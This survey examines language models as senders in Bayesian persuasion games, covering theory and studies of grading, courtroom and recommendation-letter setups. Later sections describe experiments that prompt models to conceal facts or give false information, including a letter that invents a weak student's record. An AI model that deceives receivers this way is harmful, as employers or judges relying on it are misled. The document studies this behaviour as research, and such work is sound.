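# Language Models as Senders in Persuasion and Disclosure Games

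## The sender's problem under three sets of rules

Sender-receiver games are models from information economics. One player, the sender, knows the state of the world or holds evidence about it. The other, the receiver, lacks that information and makes a decision that affects them both. Sellers and buyers are one example, and schools and employers are another. Economists have studied these games since the early 1980s. Since 2024, researchers have also used large language models as senders to see what they reveal and withhold when the game rewards them for one particular decision. The simplest of these games have exact solutions, which researchers can compare with a model's behavior.

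*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces its theory with a simple courtroom example. A prosecutor is the sender, a judge is the receiver, and the state is whether the defendant is guilty. Both players start with the same prior probability of guilt, 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. After hearing the prosecutor, the judge uses Bayes' rule to update her prior to a posterior probability. She convicts if the posterior is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the usual convention breaks ties in the sender's favor. If she hears nothing, she acquits everyone.

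The number of convictions the prosecutor can get also depends on whether he can commit to a plan before he learns the truth, and whether the judge can trust his statements to be true.

### With commitment

A signaling scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. Commitment means the sender fixes and announces a scheme before learning the state, and then follows it. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) splits this into separate requirements: the sender must choose the scheme in advance, describe it honestly to the receiver, and draw the messages from it.

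Take 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. A prosecutor who always reports the truth gets 30 convictions. One who always says "guilty" gets none, because, as Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, point out, a judge who knows of that policy attaches no meaning to the word and falls back on her prior. The best scheme lies in between. Let the prosecutor say "guilty" in every guilty case and, with probability q, in innocent ones too. The judge's posterior on hearing "guilty" is then

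0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

Let q be the fraction of innocent defendants the prosecutor calls guilty. When the prosecutor says "guilty", the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so the largest q that still produces convictions is 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor says "guilty" about all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the scheme to maximize convictions. She still convicts 60% of defendants because each one the prosecutor calls guilty is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

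When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent. If a guilty defendant were acquitted, the prosecutor could do better by sending the "guilty" message for him, which would add a conviction and make that message more credible. When the judge convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could send the "guilty" message for a few more innocent defendants and still get convictions.

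In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor chooses an investigation (which forensic tests to order, which witnesses to call) rather than randomly choosing when to lie, and the law requires him to report whatever the results are. Their other examples of commitment include a school with a published grading policy and a drug trial whose design the researchers must register before enrolling anyone.

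### With evidence and no commitment

In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold facts but cannot state false ones. The prosecutor learns whether the defendant is guilty and then decides what to disclose, without having announced a scheme in advance. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor can present proof of guilt or stay silent. If the defendant is innocent, no such proof exists, so the prosecutor stays silent.

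The prosecutor is silent about all 70 innocent defendants and at most 30 guilty ones, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt after silence is at most 0.3, and she acquits. The prosecutor therefore produces his proof in every guilty case, which lets the judge infer innocence from silence. She convicts the 30 guilty defendants and makes no mistakes.

Economists call the general version of this argument unraveling. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, lay out the steps for a sender whose state ranges from very bad to very good. A sender with the best possible state proves it. Silence then implies a lower state, so a sender just below the top also has a reason to disclose. The same reasoning applies down the scale until no sender gains by withholding.

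Full disclosure requires a receiver who rewards every small improvement in belief, and receivers with only a few options do not. In an example from the same paper, a product's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer takes a bundle of the product and an expensive add-on only if she expects a quality of at least 3/4, and in the simplest version the seller profits only from the bundle. A seller can show evidence that quality is "at least 1/2". The average quality behind that message is 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle. A seller with quality 0.95 has no reason to prove more, since he already sells the bundle, and a seller with quality 0.3 cannot produce the evidence. The seller therefore does as well as he would with full commitment. The prosecutor cannot do the same, because any innocent case can join the silent group. The seller cannot always match the result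 of full commitment either. If the plain product earns him 0.6 of what the bundle earns, the best committed plan assigns some qualities above 3/4 to the plain product, but sellers with those qualities would rather prove their quality and sell the bundle.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list other known obstacles to unraveling: disclosure may be costly, the receiver may doubt that the sender has any evidence, or the receiver may be naive about silence. Incomplete unraveling also occurs in real markets. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, cite a study of American salad dressings in which low-fat brands carried nutrition labels but many high-fat brands did not. When a law made the labels mandatory, sales of the highest-fat dressings fell.

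### With neither

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs, that nobody can check and that binds nobody. Suppose some message led the judge to convict. The prosecutor wants a conviction in both states, so he would send that message in both. The judge would then learn nothing from it, keep her prior of 0.3 and acquit. So no message can bring a conviction. Economists use the term babbling for an outcome in which messages carry no information. It is the only possible outcome here because the prosecutor wants the same verdict in both states. When the players' interests partly overlap, cheap talk can carry vague information.

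Commitment therefore increases the information the judge receives from none to some when claims can't be checked, but reduces it from full to partial when evidence is verifiable. This is the central prediction that Fréchette and colleagues tested on human players. In theory, full commitment makes verifiability irrelevant. A prosecutor who can commit but cannot lie would promise to stay silent in every guilty case and in 3/7 of the innocent ones, and to prove innocence in the rest. The judge would then convict the same 60 defendants, those about whom the prosecutor stays silent. If the announced scheme binds only some of the time, their formula implies that the prosecutor's uncheckable reports can sway this judge only when it binds with probability 4/7 or more.

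Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same payoffs. So 60 convictions is the most a sender can get from a rational judge. If a sender gets more, the judge is not updating by Bayes' rule.

### Choosing beliefs instead of messages

The prosecutor's scheme had one unknown. With more states and messages, searching for the best scheme becomes unwieldy, so the theory instead treats the sender as choosing the receiver's posteriors. Kamenica (2019) explains this change in two steps in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of the field.

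First, a scheme affects the sender's payoff only through the beliefs it produces in the receiver. The function v̂(μ) gives the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds the belief μ and takes her best action. For the prosecutor, μ is the probability of guilt, and v̂(μ) is 0 if μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

The second step asks which collections of posteriors a sender can bring about. Bayes' rule imposes one condition, called Bayes plausibility: the posteriors, averaged over all messages, must equal the prior. If τ(μ) is the probability that the receiver ends up with belief μ, and μ₀ is the prior, then

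Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀.

Under the prosecutor's optimal scheme, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty ends at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as her initial belief. A sender cannot raise a Bayesian receiver's suspicion on average, so raising it in some cases means lowering it in others. The prosecutor still gains because he loses no convictions when the judge's belief drops from 0.3 to 0, since she would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway.

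Kamenica and Gentzkow show that averaging to the prior is the only condition a collection of posteriors must meet for some scheme to produce it. In that scheme, the probability of a message in a given state equals the state's posterior after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the state's prior. For "guilty" in an innocent case, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is 3/7 again.

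The sender's problem is now short:

maximize Σ τ(μ) · v̂(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀.

This problem has a geometric solution. The concave closure of v̂, written V, is the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph of v̂ over beliefs. The sender's best possible payoff is the height of V at the prior, and the sender gains from persuasion exactly when V lies above v̂ there. For the prosecutor, V rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5 and stays flat afterwards. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6, so that is the prosecutor's best payoff. The prosecutor achieves it with a scheme that produces the posteriors at the two ends of the sloped line, 0 and 0.5.

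The difference V(μ₀) − v̂(μ₀) is the most the sender can gain from persuasion, compared with letting the receiver act on the prior alone. Saying nothing is optimal if v̂ is concave, and full disclosure is optimal if v̂ is convex. V can be found by drawing when there are two or three states, but more states require computation.

### Recommended actions

If two messages in a scheme both lead the judge to convict, the prosecutor could replace them with the single message "convict". The judge's belief on hearing it would be an average of two beliefs at which conviction was her best choice, so conviction would still be her best choice. Merging the messages doesn't change the sender's payoff, so an optimal scheme never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, and each message is then a recommendation to take one of those actions.

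The receiver has to be willing to follow it. This requirement, called obedience or incentive compatibility, says that for every recommended action a and every alternative b,

Σ (prior of state) × (probability of recommending a in that state) × (receiver's payoff from a − her payoff from b) ≥ 0,

with the sum running over the states. For "convict" in the courtroom this reads 0.3 − 0.7q ≥ 0, the condition that gave 3/7. Dughmi and Xu write the sender's whole problem as a linear program, a standard type of optimization that software solves routinely, with one unknown for every pair of state and action. A small game therefore comes with an exact answer to hold a model's choice against. In large games the program can grow out of reach, and Dughmi and Xu prove that for one natural class even computing the sender's best payoff is intractable.

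They also give an example that involves more than a yes-or-no decision. An adviser recommends one of two stocks to an investor. Each stock's short-term return is equally likely to be low, moderate or high, worth 0, slightly more than 1, or 2 to the investor. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a moderate stock and 0 for the others. If she tells the investor everything, he picks a high stock whenever there is one, and her expected payoff is 1/3. It is also 1/3 if she tells him nothing. Her best scheme recommends the moderate stock when there is exactly one and otherwise picks at random, which yields 5/9. The investor obeys because, when exactly one stock is moderate, the recommended stock is worth slightly more than 1 and the other is worth 1 on average.

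The margin is very thin, and real receivers do not reliably act on it. When Fréchette and colleagues had students play a version of the prosecutor game with a prior of 1/3, receivers whose posterior was above one half took the sender's preferred action only 57% of the time. A sender earned most against those receivers by being a little more truthful than is optimal in theory.

### Informative and still useless

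One scheme is more informative than another, in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, if someone who sees the first scheme's messages could reproduce the second's by adding noise. Equivalently, every decision-maker does at least as well with the first scheme, whatever her payoffs. Many pairs of schemes can't be ranked this way, but full disclosure, the prosecutor's optimal scheme and silence can. Full disclosure is more informative than the optimal scheme, because relabeling 3/7 of the "innocent" reports as "guilty" turns the first into the second. The optimal scheme is in turn more informative than silence.

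Yet the judge does not benefit from the optimal scheme. Without any scheme, she acquits all 100 defendants and is right about the 70 who are innocent. Under the optimal scheme, she rightly acquits 40 and rightly convicts 30, for the same total of 70 correct decisions.

| Rules | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, optimal scheme | 60 | 70 |
| Verifiable evidence, no commitment | 30 | 100 |
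| Cheap talk | 0 | 70 |

The judge's errors have changed from 30 guilty people freed to 30 innocent people convicted, but her payoff counts the two alike. A judge who needed only a 40% chance of guilt to convict would strictly gain from the same scheme, as Blackwell's definition allows. In the courtroom example, the scheme therefore increases the information in the messages and the sender's gain without improving the quality of the receiver's decisions. An experimenter who wants to know how a sender treated the receiver needs to measure all three separately.

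### Coarsening, selection and lying

Coarsening is sending the same message in several different states, so the receiver learns only which group the state belongs to. Kamenica's example is a school that improves its students' job outcomes by issuing only coarse grades. A "B" that covers a wide range of ability is vague, but it is true of everyone who receives it. Selection is choosing which true facts to reveal, as when a seller shows the favorable test results and leaves out the others. Lying is asserting something false. Under Fréchette and colleagues' criterion, a message is false if none of the statements it contains is true. If a ball is blue, saying "the ball is red or black" is a lie, while saying nothing only hides the color.

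These distinctions do not matter in the theory when the posteriors are the same. For Dughmi and Xu, a signal has no meaning beyond the belief it induces. The prosecutor can get his 60 convictions by using a forensic test that gives false positives, by choosing when to stay silent, or by calling innocent people guilty under a policy he has announced. The judge's beliefs are the same in all three cases. Anyone who studies honesty would treat the cases differently, and the difference is practical with a language model because its messages are sentences with ordinary meanings. A model that writes "this defendant is guilty" about someone its prompt describes as innocent has stated a falsehood, even if it does so exactly as often as the optimal policy requires.

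### A language model in the sender's seat

An experimenter puts a model into one of these games by describing the game in text. The prompt names the roles and possible states, and gives the prior, the receiver's actions and both players' payoffs. The output required of the model varies.

In one setup, the model chooses the signaling scheme. Lin and colleagues adapt the courtroom example to a professor who grades students for an employer. One third of the students are excellent. The professor gains 1 for each student hired; the employer gains 1 for an excellent hire and loses 1 for a weak one. The professor chooses η, the probability of presenting a weak student as excellent. For η up to 1/2, the expected payoffs are (1 + 2η)/3 for the professor and (1 − 2η)/3 for the employer, so the professor's optimum is η = 1/2, which gives the professor 2/3 and the employer 0. Lin and colleagues also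 present the game as bare mathematics and as a sale, to test whether a model finds the same structure in each version. A standing instruction tells the model that it is a "self-interested rational player" and must take any strategy with a higher expected payoff, even if the improvement is small. The design therefore tests whether the model can find the optimum when told to look for it, and is weak evidence about what the model would do without that instruction.

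In the other layout the model sees the state and writes a message, which serves as the signal. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, put the state in the sender's prompt along with the prior, the payoffs and the actions. A second language model, kept unchanged throughout, reads the message and replies, and a program sorts the reply into one of the permitted actions. The score is the persuasion gain. Cheng and You present the theory with commitment, but in the training game they describe, the receiver gets the message without any announced scheme. In practice, this makes the model closer to a cheap-talk sender than to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. An experimenter can still estimate the scheme a model follows by running the same prompt many times in each state and counting the messages, though this is much harder when every message is a new paragraph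 than when the messages are a few fixed words.

*Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) separates the signaling scheme from framing, which is language that may shift the receiver's belief in a way Bayes' rule does not justify, such as a flattering description of the sender. A paragraph from a language model usually contains both, and the persuasion gain does not separate their effects.

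How much this matters depends on who plays the receiver. The simplest receiver is a formula. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes the textbook version, which updates on the announced scheme and takes the action with the highest expected payoff, as background to its case for simulating how people really decide. With this receiver, Bayes plausibility holds automatically and any gain to the sender must come from information. A second language model or a human volunteer can read ordinary prose, which the formula cannot, but may also misjudge the odds or respond to tone. The sender's gain can then exceed the limit set by V.

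## Can language models work out the optimal signaling scheme?

A sender with commitment has to find a good scheme before announcing it. The most direct test is to ask a model for its signal probabilities and compare them with the exact answer. Lin and colleagues ran this test, in which the model has to solve the game itself, on five models. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a program to search for the writing instructions that make a model's letters most persuasive, so ordinary code around the model does much of the solving.

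### Asking for the probabilities

In Lin and colleagues' grading game, the professor does best by presenting weak students as excellent with probability η = 1/2, which gives him a payoff of 2/3. The sender's best payoff is the same in the sales version and the purely mathematical version.

The mathematical prompt sets up much of the problem for the model. It lists the two states, the prior, and both players' payoffs for every combination of state and action. It also gives each player's expected payoff as a sum over four unknown probabilities, two for the sender and two for the receiver. The model must return a short analysis and two numbers: x₁, the probability of sending the favorable signal in the bad state, and x₂, the probability of sending it in the good state.

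Lin and colleagues print one complete log, from OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025 that works through a problem at length before answering. From Bayes' rule, o3 derived the receiver's posterior after the favorable signal:

x₂ / (2x₁ + x₂).

The receiver acts on the signal only if this is at least 1/2, which requires x₂ ≥ 2x₁. So o3 set x₂ to 1 and x₁ to 0.499, for an expected payoff of 0.666. A second copy of o3, playing the receiver, calculated that following the signal would earn it about 0.0007 on average, and accepted. The first copy's expected payoff was less than 0.001 below the textbook optimum, and it did not have to rely on the receiver to break a tie in its favor.

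In the full study, Lin and colleagues ran each model 12 times in each of 87 settings. Theory supplies a solution for 62 of these, and only models that did well on those 62 would go on to the settings without a settled solution. The researchers scored each model by the Pearson correlation between its payoffs and the theoretical ones, which is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

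| Model | Type | Correlation with theory |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Chat | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 0.28 |

Lin and colleagues passed the two reasoning models and dropped the three chat models, which answer without first working through the problem at length. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 give the cleanest comparison because the company trained both from the same base model. The OpenAI chat models are also small, which may partly explain their low scores.

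### What the correlation measures

These figures are weak evidence about persuasion. Of the 62 settings with known solutions, 56 are bargaining games, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Only six are persuasion games, and all six have the same theoretical payoff, 2/3, so a correlation can't be calculated for them alone. Nearly all of o3's score comes from bargaining games whose right answers are 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3. The correlation calculated from o3's published averages is 0.89 with or without the six persuasion settings.

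A correlation also ignores distance. A sender that earned exactly half of the best payoff in every game would score a perfect 1.

The payoffs themselves are more useful. Here are o3's results in the six persuasion settings, where a failed agreement counts as a payoff of zero:

| Version | Who proposes | Agreements in 12 runs | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | The sender | 11 | 0.61 |
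| Grading | The sender | 10 | 0.55 |
| Selling | The sender | 10 | 0.55 |
| Mathematical | A coin flip decides | 12 | 0.52 |
| Grading | A coin flip decides | 11 | 0.39 |
| Selling | A coin flip decides | 12 | 0.53 |

When the sender proposed, its average payoff fell short of 2/3 almost entirely because some runs ended without agreement. Eleven payoffs of 2/3 and one of zero average 0.61, and ten payoffs of 2/3 and two of zero average 0.56. So in all three versions of the game, o3's scheme was at or very near the optimum in the runs that ended in agreement, which were 31 of the 36. This is better evidence that o3 can find the optimal scheme than the correlation is. The optimum itself may explain the five failures, because at η = 1/2 the employer earns zero whether she follows the grades or ignores them, so a model playing her loses nothing by refusing.

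The lower averages in the coin-flip settings are probably due more to the benchmark than to o3. When the coin picks the receiver, she proposes the scheme she wants. Even full honesty earns her only 1/3, yet Lin and colleagues list 2/3 as the correct payoff for the proposer. The averages, between 0.39 and 0.53, are about what would result if senders who proposed earned 2/3 and receivers who proposed insisted on honesty and earned 1/3.

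### Who proposes first

Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to make an argument about persuasion, and they used language models as solvers to check it. In the standard theory, the sender knows the state and announces his scheme before the receiver can demand anything. Lin and colleagues argue that economists have conflated these two advantages.

The grading game separates them. As long as the employer follows the grades, the two payoffs add up to 2/3, and η only determines how the players share it. If the professor moves first, he picks η = 1/2 and gets the full 2/3. If the employer can instead announce first that she will ignore all grades unless he grades honestly, he complies, because honest grading earns him 1/3 and being ignored earns him nothing. His payoff is then half what it was when he moved first, even though he knows just as much about the students.

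For players in a long-term relationship, Lin and colleagues borrow a prediction from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, in which two players take turns making offers and the division approaches an equal one as they become more patient. Dividing 2/3 equally gives each player 1/3, which in the grading game means η = 0, or complete honesty. So the sender should get close to 2/3 if he always makes the proposals, and close to 1/3 if the players alternate.

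The two players negotiated for up to ten rounds, with a 10% chance after each round that the talks would end. They then played the policies they had settled on. In the mathematical version, o3 proposers earned 0.66 when roles were fixed and 0.49 when they alternated. Across the six long-term persuasion settings, the correlation between actual and predicted payoffs was 0.94 for o3 and 0.93 for R1. Lin and colleagues conclude that alternating offers lead to fairer outcomes in persuasion, as they do in bargaining.

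The comparison also changes who proposes first, though. With fixed roles the sender always did, and with alternating roles a coin toss decided. The average of 0.49 has a standard deviation of 0.17, as a roughly even mixture of 2/3 and 1/3 would. About nine of the 12 games ended at the first proposal. The log described above comes from this alternating setting. The coin toss chose the sender, who proposed 0.499, and the receiver accepted at once. These results fit a simpler explanation, that whoever proposes first gets what they want and the "fair" average results from the coin toss.

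That story still supports the narrower claim that much of the sender's gain depends on moving first, but it gives little support to the idea that o3 worked its way to a compromise. The 0.94 also shows again that a correlation can be high even when predictions are well off. In the three alternating settings, o3's proposers averaged 0.44, a third more than the predicted 0.33, and that gap barely lowered the correlation.

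### Calculation or recall

The grading game and the courtroom game are the field's two standard teaching examples. They appear in survey articles and very likely in many lecture notes that model developers have used as training data. Lin and colleagues change the story but keep the share of good cases at one third and the answer at one half, so a model could answer correctly by recognizing the game. If o3 had memorized the solution, it could well have memorized the derivation in its log too, even though that derivation looks like real calculation.

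Changing the numbers would help to tell the two apart. Let a fraction p of students be excellent, and let the employer lose L on each weak hire instead of 1. She follows a good grade as long as p ≥ L(1 − p)η, so the professor's best choice is

η = p / (L(1 − p)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. With p = 1/3 and L = 1 this is the familiar 1/2. With p = 0.2 and L = 3 it is 1/12, which a model is unlikely to have seen attached to this story. A model that still answered 1/2 would have given itself away. Games with three or more states and actions would be harder again, because the answer is then a whole table of probabilities, and a linear program can still supply the correct one.

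It makes more sense to score such a test by calculating what the model's scheme would earn from a Bayesian receiver and comparing that with the best possible payoff. The distance between the model's η and the correct η is a poor measure because the sender's payoff drops sharply just above the optimum. In the standard grading game, a professor who chooses an η of 0.45 earns 0.63, but one who chooses 0.501 earns nothing from an employer who follows Bayes' rule, because the employer no longer believes good grades enough to act on them.

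The sudden drop in the sender's payoff matters more when the sender is unsure of the receiver's prior, which textbook versions of the problem state. Suppose a third of students are excellent but the employer believes the figure is 30%. At η = 0.499, her posterior after a good grade is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.499), or about 0.46, so she hires nobody and the professor earns nothing. A professor who allowed for this and chose η = 3/7 would keep her hiring and earn 0.62, slightly less than the 0.67 that η = 0.499 would earn if her prior were correct.

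The proof in *Information Design With Large Language Models* uses a general form of this safeguard, taken from earlier work by Zu and colleagues. The sender makes every recommendation slightly more convincing than the receiver requires, and compensates by occasionally revealing the state outright, so that the scheme remains Bayes plausible. If the error in the prior is small, the scheme stays close to the optimal one. By this standard o3's choice of 0.499 was sensible, though it protects only against very small errors.

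*Learning to Design Information* (2026) drops the assumption that the designer knows the receiver's prior belief. The designer chooses a scheme for the same receiver in each of many periods and learns her belief from her actions. The receiver is strategic, so she may act in ways meant to mislead the designer about what she believes. One of the paper's benchmarks is the total the designer would have earned by using the best single-period scheme for the receiver's true belief in every period. Regret is the gap between that total and what the designer actually earned. The paper is theoretical, but its setup would be a much harder test for a language model than the grading game, because the prompt could not include the prior, which determines the answer.

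No published study appears to have asked a model from 2026 for explicit signal probabilities. The nearest evidence comes from other parts of economic theory. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that models can now work through a derivation and sketch a proof, and sets out three ways of checking the mathematics. Its worked problem, a pricing scheme to deter people from manipulating grades, comes from mechanism design, the study of how to write the rules of a game. A current model should have no trouble with the two-state persuasion game. If it can run code, it can also write the linear program and pass it to a solver, so the main difficulty in larger games is setting up the problem correctly. It is unclear how well models do when they have to identify the states, the prior and the payoffs themselves.

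### Letters in place of numbers

Li and colleagues object that the textbook game leaves out nearly everything a recommendation letter contains. In their version, the state is a written profile of a student, with grades, projects, research and internships, and the signal is a complete letter. A language model playing the employer reads the letter and decides whether to hire the student. Only the payoffs are still numbers, and they are the same as in the grading game.

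A table of signal probabilities makes no sense as a scheme when every message is a new page of prose. Li and colleagues instead define a strategy as a short instruction about writing style, such as a positive tone, or a set of such instructions with a probability attached to each. The instruction goes in the sender's prompt, along with a role, the prior, and the student's profile. The rest of the prompt and the model's weights stay fixed.

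The search is a version of Prompt-PSRO, which Gemp and colleagues introduced in 2024. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Each player starts with a single style instruction. The receiver has them too, for instance a strict threshold for hiring.
2. The program has the models play the game under every pairing of sender and receiver instructions, and records the average payoffs in a table.
3. An ordinary game solver computes an equilibrium of that table, which gives a probability for each instruction.
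4. For each player, the program prompts a language model for new instructions that would do better against the opponent's current mixture. The prompt includes the ten best categories so far. The model makes eight suggestions at a time, and the program scores them.
5. The program adds the best new instructions to the table and returns to step 2. It stops when neither player has anything new to add.

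The procedure must also include two conditions from the theory. The first is commitment. Li and colleagues copy the sender's style instructions and their probabilities into the receiver's prompt, so that the employer knows how the professor tends to write. This only loosely matches the textbook model, in which the employer learns how often a weak student gets a good letter. Here she learns, for example, that the professor uses a positive tone 30% of the time, and has to work out what that implies about weak students.

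The second is obedience. The exact condition adds up payoffs over every state and action, which is impossible when the states are pages of text. Li and colleagues estimate it from samples instead. For each student, a language model predicts what the employer will do, and the program lowers the sender's score when the letter would steer the employer toward a choice that is bad for her. They also drop the rule that each message must stand for exactly one action, because a real letter can be lukewarm.

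They added one more component because their models were reluctant to mislead. Before the search scores a letter, a language model rates how well the letter hides or blurs the truth, and the sender revises it over three rounds. The role prompt also encourages deception by describing the professor as self-interested and telling him that he may conceal facts, confuse the reader or give false information. Like Lin and colleagues' results, which came from models instructed to maximize payoffs, these results therefore provide little evidence of how models behave unprompted.

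### How close the search comes

Li and colleagues use three scenarios, including the recommendation letter and the courtroom, which keep their textbook solutions. But the courtroom prosecutor now decides how to present one decisive and two ambiguous pieces of evidence to the judge, instead of choosing an investigation as in the textbook version.

In the third scenario the police have G officers to patrol Z miles of road. A driver gains V per mile by speeding and pays a fine K if caught. The police always announce a patrol where there is one, and falsely announce one on some of the other miles. Drivers believe the announcements as long as the share of empty miles with a false announcement is no more than

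G(K − V) / (V(Z − G)).

The prompts give the police two officers for three miles. Drivers who hear nothing therefore slow down unless V is more than two thirds of K, so the police can gain from a scheme only above that threshold. The abstract of the version of *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* listed for the 2026 ICML conference gives letters, law enforcement and the negotiation game Diplomacy as its scenarios and no longer mentions the courtroom.

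Li and colleagues first ran a simplified version that can be compared directly with the theory. A language model scores each letter between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports the student, and the program rounds the score to "recommend" or "don't recommend". They report that the search reproduces the classical results in this version. After ten rounds, exploitability, the amount the players could still gain by switching to their best responses, fell to about 0.1. Since the professor's best possible payoff is 0.67, that is close to an equilibrium but some way from an exact solution.

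Performance dropped slightly with free text instead of rounded scores. In both versions, senders always described strong students, guilty defendants and patrolled roads truthfully, as the optimal scheme requires. This is easy because the truth is also what the sender wants the receiver to believe. Misleading the receiver in the right proportion of the other cases is harder.

Two of the letters show what makes up that proportion. One admits the poor record of a student with a 2.1 grade average, mentions the job that takes up her time, and praises her persistence. The other hides a weak student's missed deadlines and invents a better record. The theory calls for both kinds of letter. But the program drew each letter's style at random and the model wrote to match, so the model playing the professor did not choose a rate of exaggeration and keep to it.

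Li and colleagues also ran a longer game in which the same two players meet for five rounds and remember what happened. The program searches for short pieces of code that choose a style based on the history of play. One piece makes the professor's praise more intense after two successful rounds in a row if his average payoff is above 0.5. It switches to a neutral tone after two unsuccessful rounds if his average payoff is below zero, which is possible only if the history includes the obedience penalty, since payoffs are otherwise 0 or 1. Performance was clearly worse than in the single-round game. During the search, the rate of lying rose and fell several times before settling fairly low, which Li and colleagues attribute to receivers retaliating when the professor lied too much.

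Honesty also rose and fell during the search in the single-round game. Li and colleagues suspected that the model's safety training caused this, and repeated the experiment with a version of Llama that lacked it. The swings disappeared, but senders no longer always told the truth about strong cases. The comparison is only suggestive, because the main experiments use Llama 3.1 and the replacement is a modified Llama 3. Still, the result fits the simplest explanation, that a model trained to be honest needs no strategy to describe a strong student as strong.

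### What the model does and what the program does

Every language-model component in the main experiments is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. It writes the student profiles, letters and hiring decisions, predicts what the employer will do, judges how favorable each letter is, and proposes new styles. It never has to calculate a signaling scheme, because the program keeps the table of payoffs, finds the equilibrium probabilities and determines when to stop. *Information Design with Large Language Models: An Annotated Reading List*, by Tao Lin, Safwan Hossain and Yiling Chen, treats this kind of "language-space optimization" as a separate technique.

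Li and colleagues' results therefore can't show that Llama-3.1-8B understands persuasion, but they do suggest that a model may not need to. If someone can measure a letter's success and try enough instructions, the combined system can arrive at a policy that the model could not have derived. The method is resource-intensive because every entry in the table takes repeated play. It also needs varied instructions. Results were noticeably worse with only a few, though going beyond about 10 to 15 hardly helped.

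The outcome also depends on the receiver. Li and colleagues prove that their procedure reaches an approximate equilibrium, but the proof relies on a routine that finds nearly best responses, and the experiments use Llama's suggestions instead. The same small model plays the employer. Li and colleagues tested her separately with the professor's letters fixed as either uninformative or fully honest, and report that she learned the best response in all three scenarios. But those letters are the easiest to respond to. She might still misjudge a professor who exaggerates half the time, and a search would then tune his letters to her mistakes.

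Li and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. The rate of lying changed considerably without the obedience penalty, but very little without the announcement of the sender's styles. The second result is odd, because in the theory a professor who can't commit should get nobody hired. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender who plays for a long time develops a reputation that takes the place of commitment. The search may also provide commitment, because at each step it looks for the receiver's best reply to the sender's current mixture of styles. She therefore adapts to his policy through her payoffs, whether or not her prompt describes it.

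## Does an announced signaling scheme bind the model?

A model's success as a committed sender means little until it is clear what in the experiment does the committing.

In the textbook model, the sender fixes a scheme before learning the state, announces it truthfully, and then draws messages from it. In experiments with language models, other parts of the setup often carry out some of these steps.

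In Lin and colleagues' grading game, including the version that tests who proposes first, the model chooses its probabilities before there is any student to grade, and code then applies them. The model never has to grade a weak student itself, so it has no chance to depart from the probabilities it chose. In Li and colleagues' letters, a program supplies the commitment, and the model only writes in the style it is given. Cheng and You's persuader does not commit to a signaling scheme.

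Other researchers have looked for alternatives to a binding commitment. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model describes a scheme inside its persuasive message, but nothing makes it follow the scheme. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic games in ordinary language, has a seller make recommendations over 20 rounds, so a good record might take the place of a promise. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) studies hotel recommendations from scripted senders, which follow a rule exactly, but nobody tells the receiver the rule. In a comparable study of human senders, Fréchette and colleagues had students announce schemes that a computer enforced only some of the time.

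| Experiment | Who fixes the scheme | How the receiver learns it | Who draws the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading game | The model | Code passes on the probabilities | Code |
| Recommendation letters | A search program | Her prompt describes the styles | The program draws a style and the model writes |
| Cheng and You's persuasion game | Nobody | She doesn't | The model, after seeing the state |
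| Self-description in the message | The prompt or the model | The message describes it | Nobody |
| Repeated sales game | Nobody | From past rounds | The model, after seeing the quality |
| Hotel recommendations | A script | From past rounds | The script |
| Human experiment | The human sender | Code displays it | Code, with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1 |

### The cost of a broken announcement

Suppose the courtroom prosecutor announces the optimal scheme, in which he calls every guilty defendant and 3/7 (about 43%) of the innocent ones guilty, but he actually calls 60% of the innocent ones guilty. Out of 100 defendants, he then calls 72 guilty, of whom 30 are guilty and 42 are innocent. The true probability of guilt after that message is 30/72, or about 0.42, so the judge should acquit.

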